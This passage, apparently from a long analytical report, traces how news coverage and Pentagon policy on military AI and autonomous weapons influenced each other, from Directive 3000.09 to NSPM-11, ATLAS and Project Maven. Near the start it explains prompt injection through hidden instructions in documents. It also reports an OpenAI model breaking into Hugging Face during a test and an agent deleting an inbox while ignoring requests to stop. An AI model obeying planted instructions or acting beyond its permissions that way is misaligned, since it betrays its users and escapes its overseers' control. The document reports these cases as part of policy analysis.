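Since 2025 the coverage has turned to language models, which the Pentagon now uses on a large scale. Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, had more than 2 million users in one week. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, officials announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, when the portal already offered Google's Gemini.

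A language model receives the user's request and any attached document as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the rest. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a chatbot to summarize captured shipping records that contain an instruction, in tiny white letters, to leave out one port. The analyst may get a fluent summary with the port missing. Security researchers call this kind of attack *prompt injection*.

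In a November 2025 article for Defense News, which Marine Corps Times also carried, Aliya Sternstein reported that military officers expected adversaries to use the technique. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit, compared it to "having a spy in your ranks." In one demonstration, a researcher hid commands in a document about horses, and when a user asked OpenAI's web browser to analyze the document, it answered "Trust No AI." Sternstein did not describe a successful attack of this kind on a military network.

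The article also described a September exercise in which an AI attacker "absolutely defeated" a team of people defending a network, even though they could watch what it was doing. In that exercise AI was the attacker, whereas prompt injection turns the defender's own AI against its user, so the two dangers call for different precautions. Caspi said that organizations could not fully prevent prompt injection and should limit what a chatbot can reach. Sternstein gave Ask Sage as an example of a tool that does this. The Army had awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for it. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told her that "China is using offensive AI like nobody else" and that his company had stopped every attack on it.

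Hidden instructions could do more damage when an agent acts without waiting for a person. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, found that such instructions could turn AI tools that look for security flaws against their users. The Army is buying agents for similar work. Its Project Griffin would use them to spot intruders in Army networks and respond automatically, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," said Wayne Sok, an Army official in charge of buying defensive cyber tools. In the contract notice, the Army asked for a "master kill switch," an undo function and a record of every action.

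Sok also brought up the OpenAI model that had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test that summer. He called it a "reality check" and noted that nobody had intended it. "Now think of the intended effects," he told an audience of contractors, using an accident that involved no enemy as a reason to prepare for enemy attacks.

### An enemy to blame and a program to buy

Military officers already train against opponents who jam, deceive and infiltrate, so the exploitation frame applies a familiar worry to new equipment. It also lets a writer describe a serious weakness without accusing a general or a contractor of incompetence, whereas stories about Anduril's stalled boats inevitably made that accusation. The remedy is usually something the Pentagon knows how to buy, such as jam-resistant navigation or a professional red team.

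Journalists can take both the threat and its remedy from a single contract notice. Sherman's *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (2025), in Inside Defense, said that "emerging threats" showed the risks of autonomous systems in combat and introduced DARPA's SABER program in the same sentence. SABER's page refers to a "limited ability" to check deployed military AI for such weaknesses. *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, changed this to "no ways" to do so.

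Think tank essays can follow the same pattern at greater length. In *Defense Dossier* (Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues, 2024), the former DARPA program manager Rand Waltzman imagined small drones that imitate the radar signals of incoming missiles, so that a missile defense system wastes its interceptors on them and a real missile gets through. Waltzman labeled the scenario fiction and then recommended more research, security built into hardware, simulated attacks and confidential reporting of flaws. The proposals are sensible, and several would also catch ordinary faults.

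Enemies are a real threat, as Ukrainian drone pilots know, but a reader who looks only for them will miss failures that nobody caused on purpose. CNAS covered both kinds of risk together, describing an AI agent that began deleting a Meta researcher's inbox and ignored her requests to stop, though no one had attacked it. Defense One (2026) reported research suggesting that wide use of language models makes people's thinking more alike and can weaken critical thinking over time. This problem is even less visible, and better protection against hackers would not help an officer who has stopped questioning the computer.

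The focus on enemy interference can also mislead investigators after an accident, because false signals are not always hostile. In 2003, stray electromagnetic interference led a Patriot to report a missile that did not exist, and a crew that saw the same report today might reasonably suspect an enemy. Officials can also suspect a supplier, as they did in 2026 when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk. The autonomy directive's definition of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012, covers both accidents and enemy action.

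## How coverage and the Pentagon's autonomy directive shaped each other

Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012. Wired soon reported in a headline that a human would "always decide" when a robot kills. The directive contains no such guarantee, but reporters were still repeating the claim more than a decade later. When the Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023, the official in charge said he wanted people inside and outside the department to understand it the same way.

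### What the 2012 text required

The best-known rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate." According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where a weapon operates. A captain who turns on a ship's missile defenses during an attack has used her judgment, even if she approves none of the shots that follow. Sending a drone to look for tanks in a crowded city would require much more judgment.

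Much of the remaining text concerns who has to approve a weapon. Three groups needed only the approvals that apply to any weapon the military buys:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whether lethal or not
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

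Any other weapon needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the highest-ranking US officer), both before formal development and again before troops received it. Before development, they had to confirm five things, including a plan for realistic tests and a design that would break off an attack, or ask the operator what to do, if the attack was taking too long. Before fielding, they had to confirm six, including the test results, the operators' training and a full legal review. In cases of "urgent military operational need," they could ask the deputy secretary to waive all of these requirements except the legal reviews.

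Some invented weapons show how the categories worked.

| Weapon | Senior review under the 2012 text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives onto a tank its pilot has picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Gun on a crewed ship that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches | No | Supervised defense of a crewed ship |
| The same gun on an uncrewed ship, watched from shore | Yes | The exemption covered only crewed ships |
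| Supervised gun that picks out and shoots people attacking a base | Yes | It selects people as targets |
| Drone that finds enemy radars by itself and jams them | No | Non-lethal and aimed at equipment |
| Drone that searches for tanks by itself and destroys them | Yes | Autonomous and lethal |

The Pentagon could approve any of these weapons, including the last one.

One rule barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets by themselves after losing contact with their operators. Under this rule, a jammed drone could keep diving at the tank its pilot had picked, but if it lost sight of that tank, it could not attack a different one.

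The directive's stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements," meaning attacks that harm people or things the operators did not intend to target. Its definition of failure covers both accidents and enemy action, and six of the twelve possible causes it lists involve an enemy. The drafters did not need to choose between the reliability and exploitation frames, because a drone hitting the wrong building is the same problem for a commander whether a malfunction or an enemy caused it.

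The directive also uses the phrase "loss of control" repeatedly. Its policy section specifies loss of control "to unauthorized parties," meaning a hijacked weapon, but several later passages omit those words. A reader who knows the phrase from stories about runaway machines could easily misunderstand those passages. The directive comes closest to such stories when it requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex surroundings. It does not mention accidental war or competition with a rival.

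### Two days after a call for a ban

On November 19, 2012, two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The directive was almost certainly not a response to the report, despite the timing. A Pentagon working group led by Paul Scharre had drafted the text, which assigns duties to ten officials or groups of officials, from the chief weapons tester to the regional commanders. The Pentagon could not have written and agreed on such a document in two days. The report could at most have affected when Carter signed or how the Pentagon announced the policy, and there is no evidence that it affected either.

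Earlier stories about runaway machines do not explain the directive any better. The directive excludes unarmed, uncrewed vehicles, so it would not have covered the Fire Scout that flew toward Washington in 2010, the most widely publicized incident of the period.

The directive has more in common with the Air Force study that Werner Dahm led that same year. Dahm had warned that nobody knew how to verify highly adaptable machines, and the directive required the under secretary for acquisition to set research priorities that included new verification methods. Trade reporters had also covered this gap, but they learned about it from Dahm. Similarities between the coverage and the directive most likely arose because both drew on the same military engineers.

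The 2012 directive made the Pentagon's head of public affairs responsible for approving guidance on public affairs matters concerning autonomous weapons, which shows that its drafters already expected questions from the press. But this instruction concerns how officials talk about the weapons, not which ones they may approve, so the evidence that journalism influenced the substance of the directive is very weak.

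### How a review process became a ban

Readers were most likely to ask whether a robot could decide to kill them, and Wired's headline answered that it could not. But the directive calls for weapons that allow human judgment over "the use of force," which an officer might exercise once, at launch. It does not require a human decision about each killing, and it includes an approval process for weapons that would act without one.

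The directive's glossary may have encouraged the mistaken reading of it as a ban. It says people must keep control over the choice of targets in a semi-autonomous weapon, and someone skimming could take this for a rule about all weapons. But the same glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human intervention after activation, a definition the Federation of American Scientists quoted in a notice published the week after Carter signed the directive. The directive also names the officials who may approve such weapons, which makes it hard to read as a ban.

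"Human in the loop" caused similar confusion for years. The phrase fits into a headline more easily than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment," which needs explaining. It also suits the runaway frame, in which the usual remedy is to keep a person in control. Journalists who used it described a danger readers recognized from films and reassured them that the Pentagon had already dealt with it.

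The physicist Mark Gubrud corrected this reading in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2013. He also rejected the idea that the directive was a ten-year moratorium, which some readers had inferred from its expiration date. The Pentagon had to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years, or it would lapse in November 2022. That requirement came from a general instruction on managing directives and was unrelated to robots. In May 2017 the Pentagon issued an amended version with the same statement of purpose.

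Breaking Defense corrected the misreading again in 2019, after alarmed headlines about ATLAS, the Army's aid for tank gunners. In 2022 the misreading was still common enough that CSIS titled a piece *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The War Zone repeated the mistake in June 2023 in its article about the drone that supposedly killed its operator.

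The corrections probably failed for several reasons. They appeared years apart in specialist publications, and readers who accepted them had to give up a simple rule for a complicated procedure. The mistake also made American policy sound stricter than it was, so the Pentagon had little reason to complain about it. It may also have been useful to critics of autonomous weapons, who could hold officials to a promise the officials had never made.

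A misreading like this can lead members of the public to think they are protected by a ban that doesn't exist. It can also lead an engineer at a defense company to drop a design that the Pentagon would have been willing to consider, or a program office to refuse to look at it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, but the official who led the next revision thought people inside the Pentagon needed a clearer text.

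### The 2023 rewrite

That official was Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had tested public opinion on autonomous weapons in survey experiments. By 2022 he was the Pentagon's first director of emerging capabilities policy, and he confirmed that officials were discussing the directive, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. CSIS thought the directive did not need a broad rewrite.

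On January 25, 2023, the day the new edition took effect, Horowitz told reporters that one aim had been "clarifying the language to ensure a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon." He called the result "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. His account is the best evidence that outside discussion affected the directive at any stage, because he was responsible for the directive and described improving outside understanding as a motive.

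This evidence is still limited, because "outside the Pentagon" includes allied governments, manufacturers and campaigners as well as journalists, and Horowitz did not single out the press. ASDNews's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), which appears to reproduce the Pentagon's own announcement, does not mention the motive Horowitz gave. It attributes the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. Outside discussion probably did influence the directive, but it seems to have affected the wording more than the rules.

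The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) made some approvals easier and others harder to avoid.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt if they attack only equipment |
| Supervised weapons that defend a base from another location | Not mentioned | Exempt if they attack only equipment |
| Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | Not mentioned | Senior review, unless another exemption applies |
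| Approved weapons that developers later change substantially | New tests, but no explicit rule about a new review | New senior review before development and before fielding |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Decisions that a weapon is exempt | No explicit rule about records | Officials should document them |

Under the new rules, a gun defending an uncrewed ship against missiles would no longer need senior review. But if its makers gave it new software and a different kind of target, they might have to seek approval even if the Pentagon had already accepted the weapon.

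The new policy section also replaced the phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" with a reference to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system." The new wording is harder to confuse with a machine rebellion, whether or not the drafters intended this. Other additions, such as a flow chart showing when a weapon needs senior review, were plainly meant to help readers.

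The revised directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with added ethical principles and a new working group. Breaking Defense wrote that it might at first look like a Terminator to officials developing robotic weapons. Advocates and experts told the outlet that it was more like R2-D2, the helpful robot from *Star Wars*, because it clarified the process without adding major new limits. The article thus introduced a procedural change with the image of a runaway machine, though only to dismiss it. Lawfare also found little change in substance but thought it was now clearer which weapons needed extra scrutiny.

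Human Rights Watch agreed that the new text did not radically change the policy. It took the directive as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but called those rules an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Its partner on the review, the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, warned that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons.

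The critics and the experts whom Breaking Defense interviewed therefore agreed on most of the facts. Whether a clearer route to approval is good news depends on whether one wants autonomous weapons built or banned. Neither group described the directive as a ban, so the 2023 text and the briefing seem to have made clear that it isn't one, at least to specialists.

### How often officials have used senior review

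CSIS reported in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had tried to get a weapon through senior review, and called this perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the process was. It counted eleven requirements for approval, the same number as in the 2012 directive's two checklists combined.

A demanding review process is only one possible explanation for the lack of applications. The exemptions covered the autonomous weapons that the military most wanted at the time, such as defenses against incoming missiles. Program managers could also keep a person in charge of choosing targets, which made a weapon semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. Some may have believed that the policy banned fully autonomous weapons and so never applied. If so, the misreading in the press had a practical effect, but the lack of applications alone doesn't show why no one applied.

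Since then, the public has known even less. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in October that officials had repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been, were or would be subject to review, and called this silence "a seemingly de facto standard." Nearly three years later, it was still calling the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming." There appears to have been no public count of reviews since CSIS reported that none had taken place.

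Just Security wrote in July 2026 that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It knew of no reports to the contrary, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon. The directive alone cannot support that conclusion, because it describes how to authorize such a weapon but does not record whether anyone has. Just Security named Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, among the projects that could eventually produce one.

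Congress has asked for more information about waivers of the directive. A section of the defense act for fiscal 2026 is titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09," according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The section amends a provision of the previous year's act on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. Notifying Congress of a waiver does not necessarily make it public, so reporters may still have to rely on leaks.

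Because the Pentagon has not published the results of its reviews, journalists can describe the process in detail but cannot say whether it has ever stopped a dangerous weapon, approved a useful one or gone unused. Officials who praise its rigor and critics who call it toothless also have no public record of results to support their claims.

### The order to revise it in 2026

On May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, told a Senate hearing that the Pentagon's "policy architecture really has to scale" with its spending on autonomous weapons. "And this is where we probably lag behind," she said. Army Times (2026) covered the hearing under a headline about policy failing to keep pace with the weapons. Seventeen days later, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual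 reviews after that.

The hearing and the article may have had nothing to do with the order. The memorandum covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, including hiring, computing power and procurement, and its instruction about autonomous weapons takes up one paragraph. A document of that size was probably well under way when Ernst spoke. It is also unclear whether Ernst and the White House wanted the same thing, since policy can catch up with weapons by adding safeguards or by removing obstacles.

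Unlike the 2012 directive, the memorandum relies heavily on the idea of a race with competitors. The White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption while competitors kept developing autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight." The White House promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage."

The memorandum does not specify what should change in the directive. The update must follow a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but also of adopting only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published three days after the signing, described the memorandum as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first." That fairly summarizes its emphasis, though the Pentagon remained free to add safeguards as well as remove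 them.

### Senator Gallego's letter

On June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and wanted answers within two weeks. The questions covered protection against friendly fire, safeguards for civilians, briefings for allies, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

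Gallego's most original argument combined the reliability and exploitation frames. He warned that adversaries have a reason to trigger drone accidents deliberately, because the United States could lose bases or overflight rights as a result. For example, an enemy could feed a false signal to an armed drone that the United States had hurriedly fielded at a base in an allied country. If the drone hit a village and the ally closed the base, the enemy would have removed an American base without attacking it. Even an official who cares little about arms control might take this argument seriously.

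Gallego spoke differently to NOTUS, a general political outlet, arguing that taking people out of decisions to kill would make killing easier, "which means it's easier for you to go to war." He had not yet heard back from Hegseth's office.

The letter's footnotes cite only the directive and the memorandum, so it offers no evidence that news coverage prompted it. The letter clearly influenced coverage, though. *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), a DefenseScoop exclusive, quoted it at length and accurately. An article in Small Wars Journal was less accurate. It reported that Gallego had said the update *would* increase the risk to civilians, but he had written that any update that significantly reduced safeguards would do so, and nobody had yet seen the update.

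### Congress and the definitions

The same Small Wars Journal article quoted a critic who pointed out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive without asking Congress. A law would be harder to change. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the human judgment standard and the 2023 review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

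The draft bill explains the standard in more detail than the directive does. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The bill would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that weapons work as expected, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

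The bill's incident repository would address the lack of failure rates that left readers unable to judge the drone crashes of 2025. The bill came after reporters exposed those crashes, but that timing is the only evidence that their coverage influenced it. The directive's influence is much easier to document, because the bill's test for a weapon, that it function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries," repeats the 2012 text word for word.

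The bill drew mainly on a proposal that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced three days after NSPM-11, but it was not simply a reaction to the memorandum. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a related bill three days before the memorandum. The Arms Control Association attributed the wave of bills to unease about the administration's wider changes to military AI policy, which were also at issue in the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The association considered it uncertain whether the Senate language would get through Congress.

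The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that it would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called a "big change."

Suppose a program studies drone video, ranks 40 possible targets and recommends bombing six. An officer approves the list in a few seconds, and a piloted aircraft drops the bombs. None of the weapons is autonomous. The 2023 edition of the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems," so its rules may not apply to the program, even though the program largely determined which targets were bombed. CSIS would close this gap by counting such software as part of a weapon.

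Just Security called for a smaller revision in which the Pentagon would specify how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets and how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. Scale AI, the company that worked with CSIS on the nuclear simulations, promotes such agents as "agentic warfare." A broad definition of an autonomous weapon would bring more of them under review, while a narrow one would be easier for officers to apply. Either choice would also change what reporters can accurately call an autonomous weapon.

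The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. As of early December there was no sign of a published revision, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or updated the directive without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret. Because both earlier editions were public, Gubrud and others could check the headlines against the text. Without a public text, reporters would have to rely on assurances like the one a Defense Department official gave NOTUS in June, that humans would remain integral to deploying automated weapons.

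## The fear of falling behind and its effect on procurement

The White House's June 2026 order to update the autonomy directive relied on the race frame, which presents delay as the danger. In this frame, a safety test or a senior review is a disadvantage because a rival can pull ahead during the months it takes.

The argument is sometimes right. Suppose the Navy can field 1,000 attack drones today, 30 percent of which would fail in combat, or test them for six months first and cut the failures to 10 percent. Suppose also that a war will come while the drones are in service. If it comes within six months, the Navy has 700 working drones if it fielded them at once and none if it tested them first. If it comes later, the Navy has 700 without the testing and 900 with it. Fielding at once gives the Navy more working drones on average only if the chance of war in those first six months is above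 about 22 percent.

The answer depends on the assumptions. Fielding the drones quickly is less risky if engineers can repair them after delivery by updating their software, and riskier if a faulty drone might sink a friendly ship. The Navy could also field 200 drones now and test the other 800. So the race frame depends on estimates that somebody could, in principle, write down: how soon a war might come, how much testing would help, and how far ahead the rival is.

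### From the Third Offset to "Speed Wins"

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for a "third offset" in November 2014, and his deputy, Robert Work, became its main advocate. An offset uses better technology to make up for a rival's numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s it turned to guided weapons and stealth aircraft. By 2014 Russia and China had guided weapons too, so Work looked to AI and robotics for the next advantage. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* credits his Third Offset Strategy with first making AI a top priority for the Pentagon. In CSET's counts, the share of AI articles that described a race peaked in 2015, while Work was promoting the strategy, but the timing is the only evidence that the two are connected.

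Work did not want to replace soldiers, and told Breaking Defense in 2015 that people were the "number one advantage we have." But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, later pointed out that Work also wanted adversaries to wonder "what's behind the black curtain." Such secrecy may deter an attack, but it may also lead a rival to overestimate what the Pentagon is building and hurry its own programs.

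In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative, which was supposed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, all of them "attritable," meaning cheap enough to lose. In a speech quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Hicks said China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." Breaking Defense (2023) opened its report with the phrase "To counter China's military mass" without attributing it, and so presented the official rationale to readers as background.

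The Department of War (2026) gave the bluntest statement of this fear in the AI strategy it issued on January 9. Under the heading "Speed Wins," Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means getting a system to do what people intend. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

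Hegseth repeated the point in a speech at SpaceX that month. According to Lopez's official report of the speech, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks." Engineers normally use testing to find such risks.

More defensibly, Hegseth also wanted troops to try AI tools in the field and send back comments "within days not years," which is a kind of testing. This suits a chatbot that drafts travel forms, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, much better than a drone swarm, but the strategy covers both. Officials must report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI. The strategy also calls for measures of use and "mission impact," but not for counts of errors or accidents. It also does not estimate how far ahead the United States is, or how much of that lead a month of testing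 would use up.

### Objections to the race

Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, objected to the phrase "arms race" in her 2018 Defense One article. She argued that AI is a technology with many uses, not a weapon that countries can stockpile and count. A better program for reading medical scans does not threaten another country the way a new missile does. The political scientist Heather Roff also criticized the phrase in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019, arguing that it misdescribed a broad competition and could worsen the rivalry.

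Paul Scharre wrote in the Texas National Security Review in 2021 that military spending on AI was far too small to qualify as an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals whose military spending grows unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre still saw a danger that militaries believing they were in a race and afraid of losing it would cut short their testing and field unsafe systems.

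Scharre's point about spending is now dated. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms, according to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026). His warning about testing has held up better, since the Pentagon's own strategy now lists testing among the obstacles. Kania's argument applies more to AI in general than to drones, which a country can stockpile.

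In "Yellow Techno-Peril," a 2024 article, Kerry McInerney of the University of Cambridge argued that talk of an AI arms race with China revives the "Yellow Peril," an old racist picture of Asian people as a threatening mass. Hicks was comparing the sizes of two armed forces, which any planner has to do, but the phrase "more people" shows how easily such a comparison can slide toward that picture. McInerney's criticism doesn't show whether China is building more drones, but it is a good reason to check the figures, because readers who already find a rival frightening are less likely to ask where the figures came from.

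### ATLAS and the "killing machines" headline

Speed also matters inside a single tank. The crew that sees the enemy and fires first usually survives, and the Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS) program had the slogan "time is a weapon," according to Breaking Defense (2020). In early 2019 the Army posted a notice asking companies for technology that could "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than a crew working by hand.

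Two trade outlets treated the notice as business news. Inside Defense told vendors about an industry event at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on March 12 and 13. Defense Daily's *Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program* did much the same, though its headline could have alarmed readers outside the industry.

On February 26, Quartz brought the notice to a wider audience with *The US Army wants to turn tanks into AI-powered killing machines*. Russell told the outlet that the program looked like part of "an arms race" in which the Pentagon would drop its limits on autonomy when that became politically convenient. He meant the race as a warning, whereas Pentagon officials cite it as a reason to hurry. The article was less alarming than its headline. In it, Scharre explained that a person would decide when to fire, and he compared ATLAS to a car's blind-spot monitor.

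Much of the trouble came from military vocabulary. Sydney Freedberg of Breaking Defense explained that the Army applies "lethality" to anything that makes a weapon more effective, including a better infrared sensor. "Engage" can mean destroying a target, but officers also use it for a conversation with a tribal elder over tea. Russell thought a machine that could "acquire, identify, and engage targets" practically met the United Nations definition of lethal autonomy.

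Someone at the Pentagon noticed the problem before Quartz did. Within hours of the notice going online, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, contacted the Army to try to head off what he feared would be a "firestorm" of bad press. As far as Freedberg could tell, the Army had not officially told the center about ATLAS, and someone outside the center's staff had spotted the notice and raised the alarm. Shanahan was too late to prevent the bad press, but he was responding to coverage that nobody had written yet, a kind of press influence that an archive of articles would not show.

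Soon after Quartz published, the Army began revising the notice and drafting talking points, as Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* reported on March 1. One Army official said that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had "suggested" the changes. The new paragraph, which Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed in full, stated that Directive 3000.09 still applied, that the notice did not change Pentagon policy, and that the Army would check all uses of AI in the program against legal and ethical standards. Gizmodo's *U.S. Army Assures Public That Robot Tank System Adheres to AI Murder* pointed out that the Army left the original wording in place. The program had not changed, so Defense One's headline was wrong, although the article was accurate.

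The reassurance also revived the old misreading of the directive. The BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots* reported the Pentagon's statement that humans would always make the final decision on whether armed robots can shoot. But when Freedberg asked about the "human in the loop," a Pentagon spokesperson advised him not to suggest that the department had a requirement in those terms.

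Army engineers gave the fullest account of the design in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019). The software would suggest "objects of interest" and aim the gun, but it could not fire unless a soldier pressed a palm switch. Russell replied that the Army could easily remove that step later. He also worried that crews would get used to approving whatever the software suggested. Scharre thought soldiers would be more likely to shoot by mistake if the screen marked a possible target with bright red crosshairs than if it used yellow and their training stressed that they would answer for every wrongful death. Questions about the screen and training were more useful than the argument over killing machines, because the Army could still act on the answers.

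Nineteen months later, the Army invited reporters to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland to try a prototype.

| Feature | Early 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Advanced Targeting and Lethality *Automated* System | Advanced Targeting and Lethality *Aided* System |
| Speed | At least three times faster than a crew working by hand | Three targets in the time a crew now needs for one |
| Gun for the trials | 50 mm XM913 | 50 mm XM913 |
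| Who fires | A soldier, with a palm switch | A soldier, after choosing a target on a touchscreen |

The new name may have been a response to the headlines, but nobody at the Army seems to have given a reason. The engineers may also have had another motive, since the director of the laboratory behind the software had told Freedberg that the Army had always preferred "assisted" to "automated" target recognition. C4ISRNet's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) described the demonstration without mentioning the controversy. It compared the machine to something from *Star Wars* and explained that crews would still have to check the software's recommendations. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* reported that soldiers tried ATLAS on an M1 Abrams tank during an exercise in California in November 2022. It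 suggested that the system could be a step toward targeting systems for large uncrewed vehicles.

The Army did not keep to its talking points either. In May 2019, two months after the reassurances, its acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, told a conference about an AI-controlled turret that hunts for targets. "Notice I didn't say 'then it asks to fire,'" he said. "It just shoots." In October he said it was easier to build the whole automatic sequence first and add an interface for "safety concerns" afterward. To Field (2019), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Top US Army official*, Jette appeared to be describing ATLAS. The Army did not respond to Field's questions. If Field was right, Jette's description was hard to reconcile with the engineers' palm switch. A video of the May talk had drawn little attention, even though a clumsily worded notice had made news around the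 world.

ATLAS is the best-documented case of press influence in this history, because Defense One reported the Army's reaction as it happened, officials explained their motives, and anyone can compare the two versions of the notice. The influence was limited to a paragraph and some talking points. That doesn't show that the press was too weak to change the hardware, because if the engineers described ATLAS correctly, a soldier was always going to fire the gun, and the coverage gave the Army no obvious reason to redesign it.

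### Project Maven and the engineers who could refuse

Shanahan had reason to expect a backlash, since he had led Project Maven, which had already provoked one. Analysts could not keep up with the military's drone video, so in April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Maven to identify vehicles, people and buildings in it with software. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping with the project. Some Google employees had learned of the work from an internal mailing list shortly before, so the dispute inside the company was already beginning.

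In April the New York Times reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war." Some resigned. On June 1 a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and a week later Google published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

The Pentagon's response took longer. In 2018 it asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to draft ethical principles for military AI. Defense One reported in January 2019 that one purpose was to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley. The board delivered its proposal that October, and the Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The ATLAS coverage cannot have prompted the drafting, which was under way before Quartz published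 anything about ATLAS. The Google protest probably helped prompt it, though officials had other reasons to want principles, including the rapid growth of their own AI programs.

Maven changed more than ATLAS did because the people who objected to it were also doing the work. Google's engineers could withhold their labor, but a Quartz reader who disliked the idea of a robot tank could not withhold anything the Army needed. Google's leaders gave way, but a staff protest was not enough by itself, even when it made the news. Four days before the ATLAS story, a group of Microsoft employees asked their company to drop an Army contract for a combat headset, and Defense One reported that Microsoft's chief executive quickly quashed speculation that it would.

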